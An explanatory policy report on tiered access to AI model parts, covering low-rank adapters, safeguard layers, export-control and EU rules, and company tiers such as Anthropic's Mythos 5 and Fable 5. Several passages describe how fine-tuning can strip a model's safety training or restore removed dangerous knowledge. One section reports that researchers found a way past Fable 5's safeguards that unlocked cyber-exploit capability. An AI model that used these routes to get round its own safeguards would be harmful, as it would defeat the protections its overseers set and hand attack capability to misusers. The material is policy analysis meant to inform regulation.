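# Tiered access to AI model components and the risk that lower-tier parts restore restricted capability

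## What are the parts of an AI system, and why control them separately?

Tiered access to AI components is the practice of restricting some parts of an AI system more tightly than others. A company may keep a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which account for most of what it can do) on its own servers and publish the code that runs them. A government may require a licence to export weights but leave datasets and software unrestricted. A tier is the level of restriction that a law or policy assigns to a part or to a class of users. A restricted part requires permission to obtain, while a lower-tier part is free or lightly controlled. However, people can combine lower-tier parts with each other, or with a restricted part they already hold, and may recover the capability that the restriction was meant to withhold.

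### One system, taken apart

When a programmer asks a company's online coding assistant to fix a bug, a filter first checks the request against the company's rules. Software then adds text that the programmer never sees, such as the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the contents of the relevant files. The model, running on chips in a data centre, uses all of this to generate an answer a fragment of a word at a time. If the answer includes a command to run the program's tests, the software runs them and feeds the result back to the model for another attempt. A second filter may check the final text before it reaches the programmer.

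The weights, the central part of that sequence, are billions of numbers in a file. Training adjusts them, using an enormous body of text, until the model's predictions improve. Making them is the expensive step. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), an engineer and two law professors, reckon in *Untangling AI Openness* that a rival state that downloads an advanced model's weights can skip years of research and billions of dollars in spending.

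Weights are useless without an architecture, which sets how many layers of numbers the model has and how each layer passes its results to the next. Code implements the architecture. Training code adjusts the weights, and inference code applies the finished weights to a request. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) advises developers to save architecture and weights in separate files, because one is software and the other is data, and the two need different licences. As a side effect, someone can obtain either file without the other.

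Training data includes public web archives, licensed newspapers and paid workers' ratings of a model's answers. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when loaded with it; the coding assistant might use one trained on a customer's own programs. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Tools are anything the harness can call, such as a search engine, a program that executes code or a company database. Nobel and colleagues call the harness and tools together the application layer, and point out that two products with identical weights can behave very differently because the software around them differs.

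The safeguard layer is everything that limits what a capable model will do for a user. Refusal training changes the weights, so any copy of the weights includes it. Classifiers (the filters in the example) and account monitoring run on the host's servers, so a downloaded copy of the model comes without them.

| Part | Who usually holds it | What it costs to make | Can the holder recall it after release? |
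|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; for an open-weight model, anyone who downloads them | The full cost of training | No |
| Architecture and code | The developer, or the public under a software licence | Engineers' time | No |
| Training data | Publishers, online platforms, web archives, developers | Nothing for public archives; $25 million to $50 million or more for licences at large developers | No, and a model already trained on the data keeps what it learned |
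| Adapter | Anyone with the base weights, or a customer of a fine-tuning service | A modest dataset and a little computing | Only while it stays on a host's servers |
| Safeguard layer | The developer or the hosting company | Staff, extra training and running costs | The host can change its own filters at any time, but not a downloaded copy |
| Harness | Developers, application companies, open-source projects | Programmers' time | No, if the code is public |
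| Tools | Whoever runs the service or wrote the program | From nothing to a large business | Yes for an online service, no for a downloaded program |
| Computing power | Chip makers and cloud companies | About $25,000 to $32,000 for one high-end chip in early 2025 | Yes for rented chips, no for sold ones |

In the table and from here on, an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The licence figure comes from reporting that Nobel and colleagues cite, and the chip prices come from *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025).

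*Beyond Release* distinguishes between whether a part is available and whether people can use it in practice, which debates about AI often confuse. Available parts are often hard to use largely because of the computing power they need. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips to run in a compressed form. These cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Running the model at its original precision takes about $300,000 worth of chips, and DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, needs about $256,000 worth. These costs are a real barrier for a hobbyist but much less of one for a company or a government, and Solaiman and colleagues note that renting chips in the cloud is often easier. Developers also shrink models through techniques such as distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation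 produced versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model small enough for a personal computer, though such techniques can lose some performance.

A holder can usually withdraw a part only if it has stayed on the holder's servers. *Structured access* means offering a model only through an interface that the developer controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for access tiers run by regulators, credits the idea to Shevlane and says it lets the developer enforce use policies, monitor use and revoke access. The developer loses these abilities once someone downloads the model. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Position Paper* that, for governments, this means a careless release in one country creates an indefinite risk in every country.

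A gated download is a middle way, in which the developer gives the files only to people it has approved. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls this unreliable as a technical mechanism because approved users can share passwords or the files themselves. She still considers it a barrier worth having. Even a planned delay in releasing the files can fail. Stability AI first offered the image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

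### Fine-tuning and the low-rank adapter

The adapter can change more relative to its cost than any other part in the table, and its arithmetic shows why.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. Classic fine-tuning adjusts every weight. This takes far less compute than training from scratch but still requires a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 405B needs 3.25 terabytes, roughly the combined memory of forty H100 chips. Solaiman and colleagues list low-rank adaptation (LoRA) among the narrower methods that need fewer resources but can sacrifice some performance.

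A model stores most of its weights in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. Call one of them W and suppose that it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so 16,777,216 numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves W exactly as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns; A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA is again 4,096 by 4,096, so one can add it to W entry by entry:

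new weights = W + BA

B and A each hold 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. The 16 is the rank, and whoever trains the adapter chooses it. Doubling the rank doubles the file size.

This saving limits what the correction can do. A reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the correction can respond to only 16 features of the input and push the output in only 16 directions. That would be far too restrictive for training a model from scratch. It works on a trained model to the extent that W already contains the knowledge and the new behaviour only requires redirecting it slightly.

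An adapter does nothing on its own, because BA is a correction to one particular W and makes no sense added to the matrices of an unrelated model. It is also small enough to post almost anywhere. A user can keep B and A in a separate file, or add BA to W once and save the result as an ordinary set of weights with the same size and form as the original. The merged weights behave the same as the original weights with the adapter applied, up to rounding, so a rule that treats adapters more leniently than modified weights would treat two forms of the same modification differently.

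Fine-tuning can also override a model's safety training. According to Solaiman and colleagues, this can happen even when customers fine-tune a closed model through its developer's interface, and even when they intend no harm.

### The case for controlling parts one by one

The main reason to regulate parts separately, even though they combine so easily, is that simply choosing between open and closed models is worse.

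Solaiman offered the first influential alternative to that choice by sorting AI systems released between 2018 and 2022 along a gradient with six levels. The levels run from fully closed systems, such as DeepMind's language model Gopher, through staged release (OpenAI put out GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months), hosted access through a website or app, access through a programming interface, and downloadable models, to fully open systems, whose makers publish everything including the training data. More openness lets outsiders audit and study a system, but the developer loses control over misuse, while keeping that control through closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies. The intermediate levels let a developer compromise between these outcomes.

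Her paper also groups the parts by what people can do with them into the model itself, the parts that help outsiders analyse its risks, and the parts that help them replicate it. She rates the replication parts, such as training code and settings, as a high risk for misuse. But she acknowledges that the groups overlap. Replicating the same model requires its original training data, which is in the risk analysis group. Publishing everything useful to auditors would therefore also give imitators much of what they need.

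Solaiman weighs openness against risk, whereas the Model Openness Framework aims to encourage openness. White and colleagues wrote it to counter "openwashing", which means calling a model open source after publishing little beyond the weights. They list 17 components and three classes. Class III requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I adds the datasets and the weights saved at intermediate points in training. A component counts only if it has an open licence. The framework's list of components is the most exact of the group, and anyone drafting a restriction could borrow it. But its classes don't measure danger. They rank a release by how much a scientist could reproduce, so the highest class goes to the release that leaves an imitator the least to rebuild. The framework also has no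 entry for adapter files. It counts code that implements an adapter as training code, but it doesn't cover an adapter that someone else makes after the release.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model stack, which consists of datasets, code and weights, from a system stack, which adds the computing infrastructure underneath and the product on top. The paper came out of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 40 researchers and practitioners that Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics called in February 2024. It places safeguards in the system rather than the model because a model lacks the context to judge misuse. A request for a persuasive email about an unpaid invoice reads the same whether it comes from a bookkeeper or a fraudster, and only someone who can see the account, the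 recipients and the volume of mail has a chance of telling them apart. This is a sound argument for putting controls at several layers, but it also implies that a person who downloads the model gets it without the controls that draw on the most context.

Nobel and colleagues develop the legal side of this argument furthest. They divide AI into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application layer, and the people who do the work. Different organisations hold these components and have different interests in them. A chip designer profits from scarcity, while Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models partly to weaken rivals that charge for access. They argue that treating the whole system as either open or closed makes policy all-or-nothing and makes an outright ban on open release a real possibility, a threat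 that ordinary open-source software never seriously faced.

Perhaps their better point is that opening different parts has opposite effects on safety. Publishing system prompts and test records helps outsiders find faults, while publishing weights lets anyone remove the safeguards. American liability law may currently reward the wrong choice, because a developer that releases weights "as is" can argue that it had no control over later misuse, while one that opens its safety records gives evidence to future plaintiffs. Only a rule that treats components separately can favour one kind of openness over the other.

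Kembery and colleagues add that a rule can distinguish among users and kinds of use. For example, an outside auditor might be allowed to fine-tune a model that the public can only chat with. They acknowledge that, when they wrote, most claims about what a given kind of access makes possible rested on theory, and little had been measured. Nearly all the schemes above also rest on theory. They classify parts carefully but include no experiments on what the parts do together.

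### A tier for the part, a capability for the whole

Advocates of component-level control know that parts interact. Nobel and colleagues write that "no layer of the AI stack stands alone." They describe choosing settings for all the layers as a permutation problem in which nobody can predict some of the effects until they appear. An open-weight model that runs only on a few companies' chips is still partly closed. Cheap, widely available hardware makes the same weights matter more. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also argues that the benefits and risks of a release depend on which combination of parts the developer publishes.

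Kembery and colleagues also criticise the gradient itself. They argue that a single scale from closed to open implies that each step adds usefulness in proportion, and that it hides new combinations of access, which research had largely overlooked. Access to one part can also reveal another. In a mild case that Solaiman mentions, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a programming interface, but the research collective EleutherAI used its own testing software to work out how large the underlying models were.

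Access tiers are hard to assign because an official or company judges each part on its own, and a part shows almost no capability until someone assembles it into a system. An adapter without its base model is two thin tables of numbers, a dataset can't answer questions, and a harness can't produce text without a model to call. A part may therefore get a low tier because it does little in isolation, even though the danger depends on what people will combine it with, including models that did not exist at the time of the decision.

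A lower-tier part can work against a restriction by repairing, extending or enabling a capability. Repairing restores a capability that someone removed. If a developer trains a model to lose its knowledge of dangerous viruses and then publishes the weights, an outsider who fine-tunes the model on public papers until the knowledge returns has repaired the capability. Extending improves a capability that already exists. A model that sometimes writes working programs will get more of them right inside a harness that runs each program, returns the error message and prompts the model to try again. Enabling supplies something a capability needs to work at all, as when someone with leaked weights finds free inference code and rents the chips to run them.

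A part's effect depends on the other parts it is used with. An adapter trained on medical texts extends an ordinary open-weight model. If the developer had removed medical knowledge from that model, the same adapter might restore it, but the adapter does neither without a base model.

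## How do laws and companies sort AI parts into tiers today?

A rule needs criteria that officials can check before anyone combines the parts. Current rules are mostly based on how much computing went into a model, whether its developer has published the weights, and who the user is. A proposal for biology would use the content of the training data.

### The American control on weights

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most explicit attempt to control weights as a separate part, and it existed on paper from January 2025 to November 2026. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports of civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. BIS gives each entry on its list of controlled items a code, the export control classification number (ECCN),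 and the rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models. Exporters would need a licence to send such weights to any user in any country. The rule also extended licensing worldwide for the advanced chips that developers use to train these models.

The bureau said it chose weights because architectures and supporting code are often already public, and a competitor may find reverse-engineering them much easier than training new weights. The new controls therefore covered chips and weights, but not model code, architecture or datasets. This reasoning is based on which part is hardest to replace, and doesn't address which of the parts that need no license would be most useful to someone who already has a set of weights.

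ECCN 4E091 covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as the law firm Perkins Coie explained in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures how much computing a training run used. The bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance. The threshold was roughly double the computing used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry covered no existing model when it took effect.

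The entry did not cover open-weight models, however much computing went into them. It also excluded closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model, so the threshold could in effect move. If someone published a model whose performance took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match, closed models below 3 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer be controlled. This makes sense because a licence for a closed model achieves little when anyone can download an equally good one. But it also meant that one developer's release could change what every other developer could export without a licence.

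In January 2025 the exemption for open weights had almost no practical effect. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) noted that no known open-weight model had passed 10^26 FLOP, and that closed models had historically been more advanced. The exemption would have mattered later, because a developer with secret weights above that threshold could remove the licence requirement by publishing them, which meant giving up all control over the file. The bureau had reason to be cautious about restricting publication, since a ban would face a free-speech objection in American courts.

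The rule also sorted users. The United States and 18 allies and partners formed the top tier. A company headquartered in one of these countries could receive controlled weights without applying for a licence if it kept them in a facility that met set security standards and was outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries. The bureau would presume that licence applications for companies headquartered anywhere else should be denied. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if nothing leaves the building, but according to Perkins Coie, the rule exempted permanent employees of companies headquartered in the top tier.

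### The European line

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on "providers", the companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market. A provider must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act doesn't license exports.

Article 53 of the Act exempts a provider from the two documentation duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. The provider must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model, open or closed, must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against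 theft.

The American exemption therefore applied to open-weight models of any size, while the European one excludes the models most likely to be dangerous. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, well above the European threshold. The model would still not have needed an American licence, both because its weights were open and because its training used less than 10^26 FLOP. The European rule is weaker in another respect, because a provider that meets its duties may still publish the weights, and the Act then has little power over people who download them outside the Union.

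The EU amended the Act in July 2026. As The National Law Review reported, the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which are separate from the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

### When does a modified model count as a new one?

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them, so both regimes had to define when a modified copy gets a new classification instead of keeping the original's.

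The American rule still applied to restricted weights after someone altered them abroad. Under a "foreign direct product" rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over some items made in other countries with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) applied this to above-threshold weights that a company had trained abroad on controlled chips. A note specified that the category included foreign-produced weights that someone had "further trained or modified" after the original training, and gave fine-tuning and quantization as examples. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits to shrink the file. Without the note, an exporter might have argued that a compressed or lightly retrained copy was a different item.

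That note doesn't mention adapters. Merging an adapter into the weights plainly produces a fine-tuned model, but a separate adapter file is harder to classify. King & Spalding quote the rule's definition of a model weight as a numerical parameter within a model that helps determine its outputs. An adapter's numbers help determine the outputs once a user loads them, but training an adapter takes a tiny fraction of 10^26 FLOP, so its maker could have argued that it was not a controlled item.

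The rule was looser for a company that took an exempt open-weight model, trained it further and kept the result secret. According to Perkins Coie, the new closed model was controlled only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or 25% of total training, whichever was higher. If the open model had taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the company could have added a quarter of that, 5 × 10^25, without needing a licence. If "total" also counts the added training, the allowance rises to about 6.7 × 10^25. Either amount is more than all the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

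A similar allowance applied to approved data-centre operators, which the rule called validated end users. They needed the bureau's authorisation to train a controlled model outside the top-tier countries, but could fine-tune one there without it if this used no more than 25% of the operations in the original training. For a model just above the threshold, the limit was about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

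Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk (a third of the 10^25 threshold) and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models (a third of 10^23). The Commission calls the criterion indicative, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

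These limits are enormous compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A standard estimate puts training at six operations per weight for every token, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. For a model with 70 billion weights and a dataset of 10 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels, this gives:

6 × 70,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

| Limit on modification | FLOP | Multiple of the fine-tuning run above |
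|---|---|---|
| US: closed model built on an open one, minimum allowance | 2.5 × 10^25 | about 6 million |
| US: approved data centre fine-tuning a model at the 10^26 threshold | 2.5 × 10^25 | about 6 million |
| EU: original has systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 800,000 |
| EU: other general-purpose original, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | about 8,000 |

A high-end chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second can do the fine-tuning run's arithmetic in just under three hours, but it would need about 260 years to reach the threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model would take about 7.9 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, more than half of the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3.

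These limits cover a company that uses someone else's model as the starting point for what is nearly a new training run, but not changes that need little computing, including the fine-tuning that overrides a model's safety training. One argument for setting the limits this high is that thousands of people and small companies customise models, nearly always harmlessly, and treating each of them as a provider or an exporter would give the regulator more paperwork than it could handle. Lowering the limits wouldn't solve the problem either, because fine-tuning a model to answer questions about tax law can take as much computing as fine-tuning it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

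### The end of the weights entry

The rule behind the American control "has never been enforced", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the head of the bureau told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* records. The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the bureau's 2026 document formally rescinded it, effective 19 November 2026.

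According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for AI weights, along with the foreign direct product rule for weights, the licence exception for top-tier countries and the programme for approved data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms this and lists the chip provisions that the bureau kept: the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips, and an exception for companies that manufacture them. The United States therefore no longer has a general export-control entry for AI weights, open or closed, or the note on fine-tuned copies.

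The bureau's November rule instead restricts chips for data centres that rent out more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the statutory authority for all of the rule.

The Diffusion Rule treated online access to a model differently from possession of its weights. Its conditions for approved data centres stated that they did not prohibit access through a programming interface (API), and that this would change only if the government restricted computing inside the United States in the same way. The conditions that did regulate interfaces were meant to prevent theft of the weights. Operators had to limit how much data could leave through any interface to controlled weights. If someone could extract the weights through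 an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a well-defined function, such as answering requests or fine-tuning.

To see the scale of that test, consider a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which fills 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Spread over six months, that is about 51 kilobytes a second, far more than one person's conversation with a chatbot produces but not much for a service with many customers. A customer who asked the model for harmful help and received it would have stayed well within the limit. By mid-2026, both the companies and the Commerce Department had become more concerned about this kind of customer.

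### One model with two safeguard layers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers one underlying model under two names. It released Fable 5 to ordinary customers and reserved Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Both use the same weights but differ in their safeguard layer, so the tier depends on the filters and the user.

This arrangement depends heavily on the safeguards. In a joint system card (a developer's published safety report) of June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its own threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

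OpenAI drew a similar line in September 2026 with its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The Free Press Journal reported that the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattack and cyberdefence. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI also said that it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Defenders are the natural candidates for this access, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. A company that knows its customers has some chance of telling defenders from attackers, which a rule about weights can't do.

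Tiers of this kind keep the usual advantages of hosted access, but they are separated by a filter, the part of the system that the public can test most easily. Under the weights rule, an outsider had to steal or be given a very large file, whereas a safeguard tier already runs the restricted capability behind the filter. An outsider who gets past the filter gains some of what the higher tier offers without obtaining any new part. The tiers also depend on the weights staying secure. Anyone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would also have the underlying model of Mythos 5, without the filters that run on Anthropic's servers.

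### The letters of June 2026

The Commerce Department's response to one reported bypass showed how fragile the separation could be. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a specific company needs a licence for specific exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, Anthropic needed a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

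According to press reports that the analysis cites, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to unrestricted cyber capabilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. If those reports are accurate, the government had reason to stop treating Fable as a separate and safer product, since a user with the bypass could do much of what the restriction on Mythos was meant to prevent. The letter put both products under the same requirement.

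Anthropic replied that it could not apply the order only to foreign users at short notice, and temporarily switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. This is a practical weakness of tiers based on nationality, because a company that has never checked its customers' citizenship can't start overnight.

Lutnick partly reversed the order in a second letter on 26 June. For Mythos 5 only, the letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement. Anthropic said that the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not address Fable 5, so for a while only Mythos could return to some users, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable. The government trusted the named recipients of Mythos more than it trusted the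 filters on Fable. Fable later returned in some form, with 9to5Mac reporting that Anthropic released an upgrade, Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

The letters rested on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the bureau require a licence where an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a foreign military-intelligence user. Mondaq's analysis finds that the models' reported offensive abilities give the second ground a factual basis. But that provision concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, and the analysis finds no precedent for using it to cover every foreign person.

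The department also took two new steps. First, it appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, where the Diffusion Rule had controlled only weights. American export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter named no such item. Second, the department treated access through an API as a release of the technology. But in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that a customer who uses cloud software remotely, without receiving its code or technology, has not received an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the bureau lacked it.

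An American Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. On a broad reading, the department's position could extend to almost any AI service with foreign users. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which the government meant to control the offensive cyber abilities of these particular models and was not claiming power over AI models in general. The letter to one company does not include criteria that other developers could use to judge in advance whether their models are covered. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau could eventually publish such technical criteria in a holding category of the control list.

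For other developers, the main federal process in 2026 was voluntary. An executive order of 2 June set up a way for companies and the government to work together on releasing frontier models, the most capable of their time. On the day of the second letter, another developer said it had shown the government its new models and was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners, as the government had requested. The developer called this a short-term step towards wider release.

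Open-weight models are reportedly exempt from this federal review, possibly because the review leads to staged access, which isn't practical once the weights are published. But a review before release is most useful for open weights, because their developer can't withdraw them afterwards the way Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable.

### Sorting training data by hazard

None of these regimes restricts training data. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could make it easier for non-experts to produce weapons, but it controlled the trained model's weights rather than the data.

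This choice matters most in biology, because specialised biology models fall well below the 10^26 threshold. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released openly in 2025, has 40 billion weights and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic sequence. By the same estimate as before, this comes to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a forty-fifth of the American threshold. Lowering a general threshold would be a clumsy way to cover such models, since any number low enough to include them would also include many language models with no special knowledge of viruses.

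Its developers instead controlled the training data, leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants so that the published model would be poor at working with them. The exclusion was voluntary, and researchers have since tested whether further training can undo its effect.

The proposal for biosecurity data levels would make such choices systematic. The levels are named for and modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. A dataset's level would depend on what a model could learn from it. Most biological data would remain open. The tightest controls would apply to a small set of data, such as measurements that connect changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or how severe a disease it causes.

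A data tier restricts data that people elsewhere usually give away, and it acts earlier than the other regimes. If the data never reaches the developer, the model learns less that a safeguard layer must hide or that a thief could extract from the weights. This helps less when the information is already public. Sequence archives have shared viral genomes freely for decades, and copies exist around the world. A data tier is therefore most useful for results that laboratories have not yet produced or published. It also requires judging what future models will be able to learn from a dataset, which is harder than counting training operations.

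### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Restricted part | Exempt or lower-tier part | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule, ECCN 4E091 (January 2025; never enforced, rescinded November 2026) | Closed weights, including fine-tuned copies made abroad | Open weights; closed models no stronger than the best open one; model code, architecture and data | More than 10^26 FLOP; for a closed model built on an open one, added training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or 25% of the total, whichever is higher |
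| US letters to Anthropic (June 2026) | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including API access | Mythos 5 for trusted partners and for Anthropic's foreign employees | A government letter that names the company and its models |
| US federal frontier review (voluntary, June 2026) | New frontier models before general release | Open-weight models, reportedly | The developer's agreement to take part |
| EU AI Act, duties on providers | General-purpose models on the European market | Open-source models without systemic risk, from the documentation duties only | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
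| EU guidelines on modified models (July 2025) | Heavily modified general-purpose models | Smaller modifications, including nearly all fine-tuning and adapters | More than one third of the original training compute |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, the same model with a different safeguard layer | Anthropic's selection of the user |
| OpenAI | Full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra | Public version that refuses advanced cyber requests | OpenAI's selection of the user |
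| Biosecurity data levels (proposal) | Datasets that could teach a model dangerous biology | Most biological data | The hazard of what a model could learn |

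## How does arms export control treat parts, repairs and upgrades?

Governments were sorting weapons by part long before anyone tried it with AI. A fighter aircraft has many thousands of parts, some of them ordinary hardware and others with no other use. Refusing to sell the aircraft achieves little if a hostile air force that already flies it can keep buying replacement parts. American regulations therefore use a legal test to decide which parts count as military, and separately limit repairs, upgrades and technical help. International arrangements for missiles and for hacking tools divide controlled items from uncontrolled ones differently.

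### Two lists and the 600 series

The United States keeps two main lists of controlled goods. The State Department's Munitions List covers weapons and other "defense articles", starting with firearms (*The United States Munitions List*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations). The Commerce Department's Control List, which included the entry for AI weights, has also covered many of the less sensitive military goods since 2013.

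State's regime is the stricter one. A company that makes defense articles must register with the department even if it never exports any, according to the general provisions reproduced in Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120*. Before the reform, the regime also covered many trivial parts. For example, a civilian bracket with one hole moved to fit a fighter could need the same kind of permission as a missile. Even a minimal modification for use in a military product turned an item into a defense article, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

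Robert Gates, then defence secretary, complained in 2010 that a British C-17 transport aircraft had sat disabled in Australia for hours because American law required the Australians to ask permission before repairing it. Reformers wanted stricter control of fewer items. They argued that licensing officers who spend their time reviewing exports of brackets to allies have less time for the exports that matter.

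Under the first rules of the reform, which appeared on 16 April 2013, State's aircraft category stopped covering every generic part made for a military aircraft regardless of its significance, as the Federal Register's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* explains. Many such parts moved to a new group of entries on Commerce's list, the "600 series". An item could move only after the President had determined that it no longer warranted control on the Munitions List, according to Commerce's 2011 proposal on engines, available on vLex. BIS's *De minimis & Direct Product Rules* explains how to read the entry codes. In 9A610, the entry for military aircraft, the 9 stands for the aerospace category, the A for a product group, and the 6 marks the entry as munitions. State made further changes to the boundary in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025).

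The 600 series is itself divided into tiers. Paragraph .x of an entry typically covers parts specially designed for the military product, while paragraph .y lists minor parts that face lighter controls. BIS's *Clarification to Scope of Certain “600 series” Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs)* gives the example of a grounding strap, which carries away stray electric current. The strap belongs in a .y paragraph even if it is specially designed for a military aircraft.

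Some arms-control analysts warned that the reform would make it easier for embargoed states to find spare parts. Iran was the obvious example, because its air force still flew American fighters bought before the 1979 revolution. The analysts worried that parts would reach Iran through third countries, rather than through sales licensed by Commerce, once fewer companies had to register and more shipments could leave without an individual licence.

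The reform kept special restrictions on 600-series exports to Country Group D:5, Commerce's list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China and Iran. But these restrictions only work if the exporter knows, or the government finds out, where a part will end up. They also don't cover parts that have left the 600 series, so the legal test for what counts as a military part is very important.

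### The "specially designed" test

Some entries on the two lists name particular items. Others are catch-alls for unnamed parts "specially designed" for a listed product. State's definition of the phrase is in the eCFR's *Specially designed*, and BIS publishes the Commerce version, which is nearly the same. Each definition first covers a wide range of items and then excludes some of them. The definition applies only where an entry uses the phrase, so the exclusions don't apply to a part that a list names outright.

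An entry can cover an item on either of two grounds. The narrower ground applies when an item, as a result of its development, has properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function that the entry describes. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends an encoded signal that someone could use to set off an explosive charge. An entry for specially designed detonation equipment does not cover the opener, because its range is short and its encoding is basic, so it lacks the properties that make real detonation equipment work. The entry would cover a device with a longer range, stronger encoding and signals specific to blasting caps.

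The broader ground covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" a listed product. This includes parts a weapon needs to work and parts that only improve it. The State Department defines a major component as one without which the finished product is inoperable, and an accessory as something that is unnecessary for operation but makes the product more useful or effective. Both kinds are eligible for the same releases.

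The table shows how the State version applies to two parts: a standard bolt for a fighter aircraft, and a turbine blade that a company developed only for one fighter engine. In this example, the engine is on the Munitions List, but the list names neither part individually.

| Step in the test | Standard bolt | Turbine blade |
|---|---|---|
| Do its properties account for the listed performance? | No | Probably: its shape and internal cooling let the engine run hotter |
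| Is it a part for use in a defense article? | Yes, so the test catches it | Yes, so the test catches it |
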